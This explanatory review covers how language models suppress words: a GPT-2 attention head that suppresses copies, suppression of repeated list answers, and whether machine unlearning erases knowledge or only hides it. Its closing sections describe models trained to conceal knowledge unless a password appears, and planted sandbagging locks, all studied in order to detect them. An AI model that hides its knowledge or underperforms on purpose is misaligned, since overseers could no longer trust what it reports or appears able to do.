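These steps are the same whether or not the predicted word is correct. In the sentence about Mary and John, earlier heads predict "Mary", so L10H7 lowers the score of the right answer, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

| Prompt | Word the earlier layers predict | Effect of L10H7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John go to the store, and John gives a drink to | "Mary" | Lowers the right answer |
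| A repeated sequence of random tokens | The next token of the sequence | Lowers the right answer |
| A false statement that Google developed the iPhone, then the question | "Google" | Lowers the false answer |
| "All's fair in love and" | "love" | Lowers the wrong continuation |

To find out what L10H7 does in ordinary text, the researchers took an open recreation of GPT-2's training data and sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. These predictions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten words whose scores it lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head made a third "Adobe" less likely, which helped the model predict "passwords".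 The 80% figure may be too high for predictions that the head affects less.

### Evidence from the weights

McDougall and colleagues also used the head's weights and idealised inputs to calculate, for each token in the vocabulary, which logits the head would change if it attended to that token alone. In 84.7% of cases, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The result was similar on real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token's logit was among the ten lowered most 78.2% of the time.

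A second calculation tested what triggers the head. The researchers built a query from the direction that raises one token's logit, to imitate a confident prediction of that token, and compared it with the keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. But GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might just match identical words. To check this, the researchers built the query from the token's input representation instead. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to the word the model is predicting, not the word it has just read.

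### An ablation that keeps only the proposed mechanism

McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output to see how much of the head's effect would remain. They divided the output at each position into the contributions from each earlier token. They replaced these contributions with averages, except those from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that directly lowered that token's own logit. At "and" in the example, this leaves little more than the part of the contribution from "love" that lowers the logit for "love".

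They compared the model's predictions with its normal ones using KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical:

share explained = 1 − (divergence when only copy suppression remains ÷ divergence when the head's whole direct effect is removed)

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect. If removing the whole direct effect caused an average divergence of 0.100, keeping only copy suppression would reduce it to about 0.023. Restricting only which tokens the head could use preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%. In the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most, the full mechanism explained 88.1%.

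The 76.9% covers only the head's direct effect on the output, but that effect is most of what the head does. Removing it raised the model's average prediction loss by about 0.010, compared with 0.002 for removing the effects that pass through later components.

The share explained also depends on the measure. It was 82% for the average change in loss, where increases and decreases cancel out, and 45% for the average absolute change. These two measures can differ widely because L10H7 made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better.

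A more serious problem is that the same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a score of 50% would be weak evidence that a head performs copy suppression. L10H7 had the highest score, but its 76.9% is convincing mainly because the weights and the behaviour on ordinary text support the same account.

### The poorly understood trigger

The ablation kept the head's real attention weights, so it could not show that the head attends to a word because the model predicts it. McDougall and colleagues tested this separately by recalculating the attention using only the part of the query that raises each token's logit. This version explained 25% of the head's effect. They then allowed for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary. That raised the figure to 61%,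 even though this version did not restrict the head's output.

The rest of the query must therefore contain something that matters, but the researchers are not sure what it represents. In the sentences about Mary and John, this unexplained part contributed slightly more to the head's attention than the part that stood for the predicted name. The two parts tended to matter on the same prompts, so the unexplained part probably belongs to copy suppression. The researchers also do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word, or how strongly.

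The improved version went badly wrong on 57 of 6,000 predictions, and in 39 of those 57 the head had attended most to a capitalised word. The simplified trigger seems to miss some of the proper names that the real head suppresses, which may matter for tests on people and places.

The head's output is clearer, although the head doesn't suppress only exact copies of the word it attends to. In 42% of the cases the researchers examined, the attended word was among the ten most suppressed words, but another word was suppressed more. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed word was closely related to the attended word, such as "wrapping" when the head attended to "Wrap".

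### Testing the account on new cases

If L10H7 suppresses copying in general, it should also suppress the true answer when the prompt states it. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by changing the prompts of Ortu and colleagues. They first repeated the original experiment, multiplying by ten the attention from L10H7 and L11H10 to the false answer. GPT-2's true answers rose from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. When they strengthened random heads in the same layers instead, the model still gave mostly false answers.

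They then replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% when the heads' attention was five times its normal strength and below 70% at ten times. Strengthening the heads should have made little difference if they specifically suppressed falsehoods. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70% when the researchers strengthened its corresponding heads tenfold, and the model mostly produced words such as "the" or "also" instead. Attention this strong is far outside the normal range, and the comparison with random heads covered only the prompts with false statements. But accuracy fell, as copy suppression predicts, and in GPT-2 it had already fallen at five times the normal attention.

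The experiment also shows that suppressing a false answer does not supply the true one. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, so the model could copy it. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others.

Copy suppression also predicts part of the self-repair that follows the removal of GPT-2's name movers, because L10H7 and L11H10 then have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's share of the repair:

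share of repair = change in the component's contribution ÷ total change in the contributions of all later components

The two heads together accounted for 39%, and backup heads accounted for much of the rest. The 39% applies only to this task in GPT-2 small. When the researchers gave the two heads name-mover output from sentences about other people, the heads stopped attending more to "Mary" than to "John", as expected.

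The two suppressors also interact. L10H7 normally weakens the prediction of a word before L11H10 acts, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress the word more.

### Other models and the course of training

Similar heads exist in other models. In several model families, McDougall and colleagues found that the more a head suppressed the correct name, the more it tended to suppress the continuation of repeated random sequences. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a different method and found suppression features in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, and L10H7 contributed most to them.

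The details vary, however. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that best matched predictions to earlier words were among the three that most opposed the correct name. But *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) suggests that a negative head in the same model may directly lower the score of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. In small models trained to sort lists, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found suppressing heads that work in parallel with the copying heads, so something other than the copying heads' output must trigger them.

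In Llama-2, copy suppression was weaker and seemed to be spread over more heads. It may also depend on the subject matter. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the false statement when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect across all prompts was close to zero, so a search using only the average would have missed it.

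Nobody knows why copy suppression develops, but one theory is that it corrects early, indiscriminate copying. Dahiya and Blondin found a sequence in Pythia that fits this theory. Early in training, when the 160-million-parameter model favoured the repeated name, the head that later suppressed that name gave it less than 1% of its attention, compared with 85% a thousand training steps later. They then put the head's final weights into the early model, leaving everything else unchanged. This raised the share of sentences in which the model preferred the correct name from 32% to 69%. Across three model sizes, the same swap produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in this preference that training eventually brought.

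The transplant is good evidence that the head's learned weights can produce much of the correct behaviour. The order of events is weaker evidence about why the head formed, and Dahiya and Blondin leave that question open. Another theory is that these heads prevent overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues found that removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident overall, but the head's effect on confidence could be a side effect of suppressing copies.

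### Listing several answers without repeating one

Yan and Jia found that their Llama-3 and Mistral models avoided repeating answers in a list by promoting every answer and then suppressing the ones already listed. A model listing three French cities could instead have avoided giving "Paris" twice by recalling a different city at each step. The table shows how many lists of three answers were entirely correct, averaged over three wordings of each question.

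| Question | Subjects | Correct lists, Llama | Correct lists, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 (73%) | 118 (70%) |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 276 (13%) | 221 (11%) |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,235 (14%) | 799 (9%) |

Yan and Jia analysed only the correct lists, so the results for songs and films cover a small and probably well-known part of each dataset. Some of the lists they excluded may also have been correct, because the grading required an exact match and rejected "Mission: Impossible" when the dataset had the longer title of one film in the series.

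They first tested which words the model relied on. They added noise to the representation of the subject or of an earlier answer, which made the next answer less likely, and then restored the model's normal activity in one place at a time. Restoring activity at the most important places raised the next answer's probability by about 0.55, whether the noise was on the subject or an earlier answer. The model uses its earlier answers, but this experiment does not show whether it uses them to avoid repetition or to recall more cities.

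To separate these uses, Yan and Jia developed a method called Token Lens, which isolates what attention brings to the final position from a chosen word. For each head, they calculated

information from the word = sum over its tokens of (attention weight × value vector)

A head's value vector for a token is the information the head would bring from that token if it gave it full attention. The value vectors from all the heads in a layer were combined using the layer's output weights and converted into logits. If the chosen word is "Paris" and the logit for "Paris" is negative, attention to the earlier "Paris" directly lowers the chance of a repeat.

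MLP blocks cannot read earlier positions, so the researchers studied them with attention knockout. They set every head's attention from the final position to the chosen word to zero in all layers, and compared the MLP outputs with and without it:

effect of the word = MLP logits with normal attention − MLP logits with attention to the word blocked

In the middle layers, attention mainly brought information about the country to the final position, and the MLP blocks used it to promote all three cities. In the late layers, attention to "Paris" lowered the logit for "Paris". The MLP blocks lowered it further, but only when attention could read the earlier answer. The late layers also suppressed the subject, which would be a wrong answer.

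The knockout also had an effect that Yan and Jia did not expect. When the model could attend to "Paris", its MLP blocks also promoted cities it had not yet listed. Blocking that attention therefore removes some of the model's recall along with the suppression, so "Paris" might not return even if nothing else suppressed it.

Yan and Jia also asked whether separate heads promote and suppress answers. They counted a head as promoting or suppressing a word if its contribution was more than one standard deviation above or below the average for its layer. Heads that often promoted one of the answers or the subject also often suppressed one. This may mean that the same heads do both, but a head with generally large outputs would also often cross both thresholds.

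The pattern also held in lists of five films, the only longer lists for which both models gave at least 100 correct responses. Yan and Jia acknowledge that converting intermediate activity into logits can be unreliable, especially in early layers, and that they could not fully separate recalling an answer from amplifying one already recalled. Their knockout experiments are good evidence for how the suppression signal travels. But the experiments measured changes in the MLP outputs, not how often the model started repeating cities, so they do not show that the model needs this signal to avoid repetition.

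### Suppressing a word or blocking a referent

The study of L10H7 explains one head in a small model in great detail, while the study of lists covers two larger models and three topics but does not identify particular suppressing heads.

| | L10H7 | Lists of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model predicts a word already in the text | The list already contains the answer |
| What attention reads | The earlier occurrence of the word | The earlier answer |
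| What the components write | Lower logits for the word and its relatives | Lower logits for the answer, first from attention and then from MLP blocks |
| Main gap | Part of the query is unexplained | No count of repeated answers after removing the suppression |

The lists may involve copy suppression, since the MLP blocks promote "Paris" again before attention suppresses it. To test this, researchers could weaken that promotion and check whether late attention to the earlier "Paris" falls. If that attention stays the same, the trigger for suppression is probably the word's place in the list rather than the model's renewed prediction of it.

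Llama-2's forbidden-word heads could work by a similar mechanism, because a ban on "California" puts the word in the prompt. Some of these heads also suppressed the word when the prompt mentioned it without banning it.

All these components act on words that are already in the text. If a user asks which sport an athlete plays and the prompt does not mention the sport, a head such as L10H7 has no earlier occurrence to attend to. A lasting block on a referent would have to work without an earlier occurrence, and across different wordings of the question. Researchers who suspect such a block should use prompts that never contain the answer or a closely related word, and score only the first point at which the model could give the answer.

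## Testing suppression created by training a model to forget

A head such as L10H7 can only suppress words that are already in the text. Training a model to forget a subject could create a more lasting block that works even when the prompt never contains the answer. This training also gives researchers better test cases than ordinary knowledge refusals. When Gemma declines to discuss an unfamiliar player, researchers can't be sure what it learned about that player. If they invent an author, teach a model about her and then train it to forget her, they know what the model learned and can compare it with a model that was never taught about her.

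Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without training a new one from scratch, but it may only block the knowledge from reaching the output. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning", and reserves it for methods that approximate a model trained without the data. Training a model to refuse doesn't meet this standard, because a model trained without the data might answer partially, work out the answer from other material, or fail without refusing.

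Much of the research uses TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers teach a model about all of them, then train it to forget some. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) shows how a small Llama model replied to a question about the jobs of one author's parents, before and after different kinds of unlearning. The original model answered that Hina Ameen's father was a real estate agent and her mother a doctor. After unlearning, one version produced stray characters, one replied "I'm not sure", and one made the father a doctor and the mother a locksmith. A model that still contained the right answer could have given any of these replies.

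### A suppressed feature in a small network

The autoencoder that Samanta and colleagues trained to stop reporting feature B is small enough for them to calculate every contribution. Each of its 16 features is present 10% of the time, and it rebuilds them from four hidden numbers:

hidden numbers = encoder weights × input

output = max(0, decoder weights × hidden numbers + bias)

Any negative score therefore becomes an output of zero. In the main experiment, the researchers fixed the encoder so that B and another feature, A, lay at opposite ends of one axis. This means that removing B's direction also removes A's. Projecting out the direction reduced detection of B to chance, but it also raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046.

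The researchers instead suppressed B's output by training the network to minimise

loss = average of (output − input)² over the 16 features + (output for B)²

B's own reconstruction error is still part of the average, but it counts only a sixteenth as much as the penalty on B's output.

Their detection score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the output for B is higher on a random input that contains B than on a random input that doesn't, counting ties as half. Chance level is 0.5, and a score below that means the output tends to be higher when B is absent. The table gives averages over 100 networks.

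| Output for B | AUROC | Mean squared error when B is absent |
|---|---|---|
| After suppression | 0.505 | 0.000 |
| With the old bias restored | 0.815 | 0.001 |
| With the absolute value of the score | 0.159 | 0.912 |

Restoring one number, the saved bias on B's output, brought back most of the network's ability to detect B. Suppression had pushed B's score below zero, where every score produces the same output, but the score was still usually higher when B was present. But with a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored network detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

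Taking the absolute value also turns a negative score into a positive output, but it reverses the order of negative scores. Suppose the bias is −1 and, at a certain feature size, B raises the score by 0.3 and A lowers it by 0.3. The score is −0.7 with only B present, −1.3 with only A, and −1 with neither. The absolute values are 0.7, 1.3 and 1, so the output is lowest when only B is present. A researcher who tested only inputs containing B would see the output rise and might conclude that detection had returned. Testing inputs without B would reveal the mistake, as testing referents the model never learned does in a language model.

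When the encoder was fixed, information about B had to survive in the hidden numbers. When the encoder could also change, restoring the bias left the AUROC at 0.501, because B's contribution to the hidden numbers had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.0023.

B's contribution also shrank without the penalty on B. When the researchers took networks that already suppressed B and trained only the other 15 outputs, B's contribution fell to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B set to zero in every input, it stayed at 0.2. The network has only four numbers to represent 16 features, so B's signal disturbs the other outputs, and training those outputs reduces the disturbance by shrinking the signal. Further training on other outputs can therefore weaken a feature that the network still represents but no longer outputs.

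The remaining traces of B were fragile. After suppression, a classifier made of many small decision trees detected B from the hidden activations with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931, and adding a little noise reduced this to 0.502.

The results also depended on the network's design. With a second trainable layer between the fixed encoder and the output, restoring the bias gave only 0.538. When a smooth function replaced the cut-off at zero, suppression made the output for B about 19 times smaller, but the output still ranked the inputs about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.851.

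Even in this toy model, restoring the bias requires a copy saved before suppression, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way. When they raised the bias for a suppressed token in a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, the token's probability rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. But raising a token's bias always raises its probability, so this increase is not evidence of recovery.

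### Comparison with a model that never had the data

The natural reference for an unlearned language model is a retain model, which is trained in the same way but without the data to be forgotten. TOFU makes this comparison practical because researchers only need to repeat a short round of training. As *Co-LMLM* (2026) explains, TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value from a test that compares the two models' outputs on questions about the forgotten authors. Researchers commonly accept a value above 0.05, although this means only that the test found no clear difference. Even if the outputs are similar, the unlearned model may still contain the facts.

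Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, looked for such facts inside the model. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original model, which learned about every author, and record the log-probability of the correct answer.
2. Replace its activity at one layer with the retain model's activity, at the positions where it predicts the answer, and measure how far the log-probability falls.
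3. Repeat the replacement with the unlearned model's activity.

If the knowledge is gone, the unlearned model's activity should do as much damage as the retain model's:

erasure at a layer = fall with the unlearned model's activity ÷ fall with the retain model's activity

Lee and colleagues limit this ratio to between 0 and 1 and average it over layers, giving more weight to layers where the retain model's activity does more damage. As a check, they scored 1-billion-parameter Llama models trained without some of the authors. A model trained without half of the relevant authors scored 0.50, and one trained without a tenth of them scored 0.15.

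In one example, the correct answer was "historical fiction", and the researchers had trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". At layer 13, the retain model's activity lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's activity lowered it by 0.30, so the erasure was 0.23 (0.30/1.30). The overall score was 0.21. Converting each layer's activity directly into word scores instead gave 0.80, which would suggest that most of the knowledge was gone. The researchers' explanation is that training had shifted the activity into a form that the output weights could not read but the original model's later layers could still use.

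Another model trained to reply "I don't know" scored only 0.08 on average. It scored below 0.05 for names, book titles and other details, but 0.62 for yes-or-no questions. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly negates a "yes", so learning it changes deeper layers, although only 21 of the 361 questions were yes-or-no questions. Other methods removed more, and in a comparison of one well-performing model from each of eight methods, two scored above 0.77, the boundary that best separated models trained on the forgotten data from models trained without it.

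A low score is good evidence that the unlearned model's activity still carries the fact, because the original model can use it. The score does not show that removing a component would let the unlearned model produce the answer, and it does not identify a component to remove.

The retain model is also an imperfect reference. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small open models, then repeated the training without the facts to be forgotten. When they ran this second training again, the log-probability changed by up to 0.93 for nine facts in ten, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. A difference of that size between an unlearned model and its reference could be noise.

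The wording of the questions made a larger difference. Some unlearned models matched the reference well on the wordings used in training, but on new wordings they assigned the forgotten facts a probability about 17 times that expected for facts they had never learned. Matching the reference on the training wordings is therefore weak evidence of erasure.

Yang and Yeung also compared forgotten and never-learned facts within each model, which requires no retain model. With four facts in each group, the smallest p-value their rank test can produce is 1/70. That is too large to remain significant after correction for 20 candidate models, so the test could not have detected leftover knowledge in any model, however much remained. Never-learned facts are easy to add because they require no training. With 16 of them, the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, and the test found leftover knowledge in 498 of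 820 unlearned models.

### When further training teaches the answer again

Researchers often look for hidden knowledge by training the unlearned model a little more. If the forgotten answers return quickly, they usually conclude that the model still had the knowledge, although the extra training may have taught it how to answer the test questions.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed this with Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. They created ten multiple-choice questions about each TOFU author and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy also rose significantly on questions about other authors, whom it had never learned about. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark, patterns that help a model choose the right option without knowing anything about the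 person. They recommend that tests of unlearning add as little information as possible, and that researchers report how much they added.

Giving the retain model the same extra training provides a control:

gain due to leftover knowledge ≈ gain of the unlearned model − gain of the retain model

Suppose the unlearned model's accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, and the retain model's from 20% to 45%. Leftover knowledge then accounts for only about 15 points of the unlearned model's 40-point gain.

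Lee and colleagues made this comparison by training the unlearned models and the retain model for one pass through the forgotten questions. They measured how closely the generated answers matched the correct ones, and the unlearned models improved far more. Their score comparing the two gains averaged 0.20, the value for a model that gains nine times as much as the retain model. New learning alone cannot easily explain a gap that large. However, some of the advantage might come from familiarity with the authors' names rather than with the facts.

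Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, compared several unlearning methods in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it to forget 40 TOFU questions, then retrained it on a tenth of those questions and tested it on the rest. The score, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced, was 90.4 before unlearning.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining |
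|---|---|---|
| Prefer a refusal to the correct answer | 19.6 | 87.4 |
| Make the correct answer less likely | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| The researchers' own method | 17.8 | 31.8 |

The researchers did not retrain a retain model for comparison, and the 40 questions cover only about two authors, so the retraining examples may have revealed something about the other answers. But all three versions started with similar scores and received the same amount of retraining. New information alone therefore cannot explain why the version trained to refuse recovered so much more than the others. Most of its recovery depended on examples from the forgotten set, since retraining it on 1,000 unrelated instructions raised its score only to 26.6.

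Researchers can avoid teaching the answers again by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found which words in a question had most influenced the original model's correct answer, then told the unlearned model to focus on those words. On average, this recovered 51% of forgotten answers about BBC news articles and 31% about the Harry Potter books, compared with 34% and 15% for a baseline method. The added instruction repeats words from the question without supplying the answer, but trying many combinations of words gives the model more chances to guess correctly. Researchers could measure how often such guesses succeed by giving the same prompts to a retain model.

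### Does unlearning create suppressing neurons?

Yang, Kim and colleagues proposed that unlearning often leaves the neurons that support an answer in place and creates others that push it down. They estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer as

influence = activity × gradient of the answer's probability

The researchers compared these values before and after unlearning, using questions about celebrities. With most methods, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. With one common method, the new negative influence appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens a head reads from, so the training may have cut the link between the celebrity's name and the answer.

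That method left another sign of suppression. When the researchers converted the activity in layers 18 to 27 into word scores, the correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 20% of the time. For a model with no information about the person, the rate should be about 50%. A rate this far below chance suggests that training lowered the correct answer's score without erasing the information that distinguishes it from other answers.

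Yang and colleagues did not ablate the suspected neurons. Gradients describe small changes, so they can be a poor guide to the effect of complete removal. Oskin's results also show that negative contributions are common even in models not trained to forget. Yang and colleagues' own unlearning method penalises growth in negative influence, and the model trained with it recovered least after retraining. This fits their explanation but is indirect evidence. A direct test would return the most negative neurons to their activity in the original model, then check whether the model answers correctly about forgotten authors more often than it guesses correctly about authors it never learned about. That activity may itself encode the answer, so the test should also include mean ablation.

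### Planting a suppressor and looking for it

A search method is easier to evaluate when researchers know what it should find. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a gate that detects questions about forgotten TOFU authors and redirects the model's activations as it runs. The model runs unmodified on other questions. The gate is a suppressor with a known location, and switching it off must restore the answers because the weights never changed. It would make a useful positive control, although an easy one, because developers added it from outside and the model did not learn it.

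Yang and Yeung planted an even simpler suppressor by subtracting 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers. In 12 of 45 runs, the altered model passed every test they based on its outputs. The subtraction affects only the final scores, so testing earlier layers, for example by patching their activity into the original model, should still show that the facts are intact.

Learned suppressors are a more realistic challenge. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to play a word game by giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The model must represent the word in some way to give useful hints. The researchers know the word but don't know in advance which components keep it out of the replies.

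*Seamless Deception* (2026) studies models trained to conceal knowledge of ordinary subjects, such as Einstein, unless the prompt contains a password. The password allows the kind of matched comparison that Wang and colleagues used for forbidden words. Researchers can use it to confirm that the model still has the knowledge. They can then patch components between prompts with and without the password to find candidate suppressors, and ablate those candidates on new prompts that lack the password. They also need a control for the password, because some components may respond to the extra text without suppressing anything.

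*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) traced planted locks in three open models to a single axis of the residual stream. Interventions based on this account restored the locked ability where the account predicted. Reading an answer from a model's activity is a weaker result than restoring the model's ability to give it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a readout scored 0.85 on general exam questions whose answers a model was concealing, compared with 0.30 on questions it could not answer. This shows that the knowledge was still accessible after training, but does not identify which component conceals it.

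A method that cannot find a planted suppressor is unlikely to find one that arose in ordinary training. Finding a planted one is less informative, because training a model to respond to a single password may produce a much simpler mechanism than ordinary training does. Researchers could make the test harder by inventing three groups of authors. They would teach the model about the first two groups, plant suppressors only for the first, and never teach it about the third. The people searching for the suppressors should not know which authors belong to which group until they have committed to their answers.
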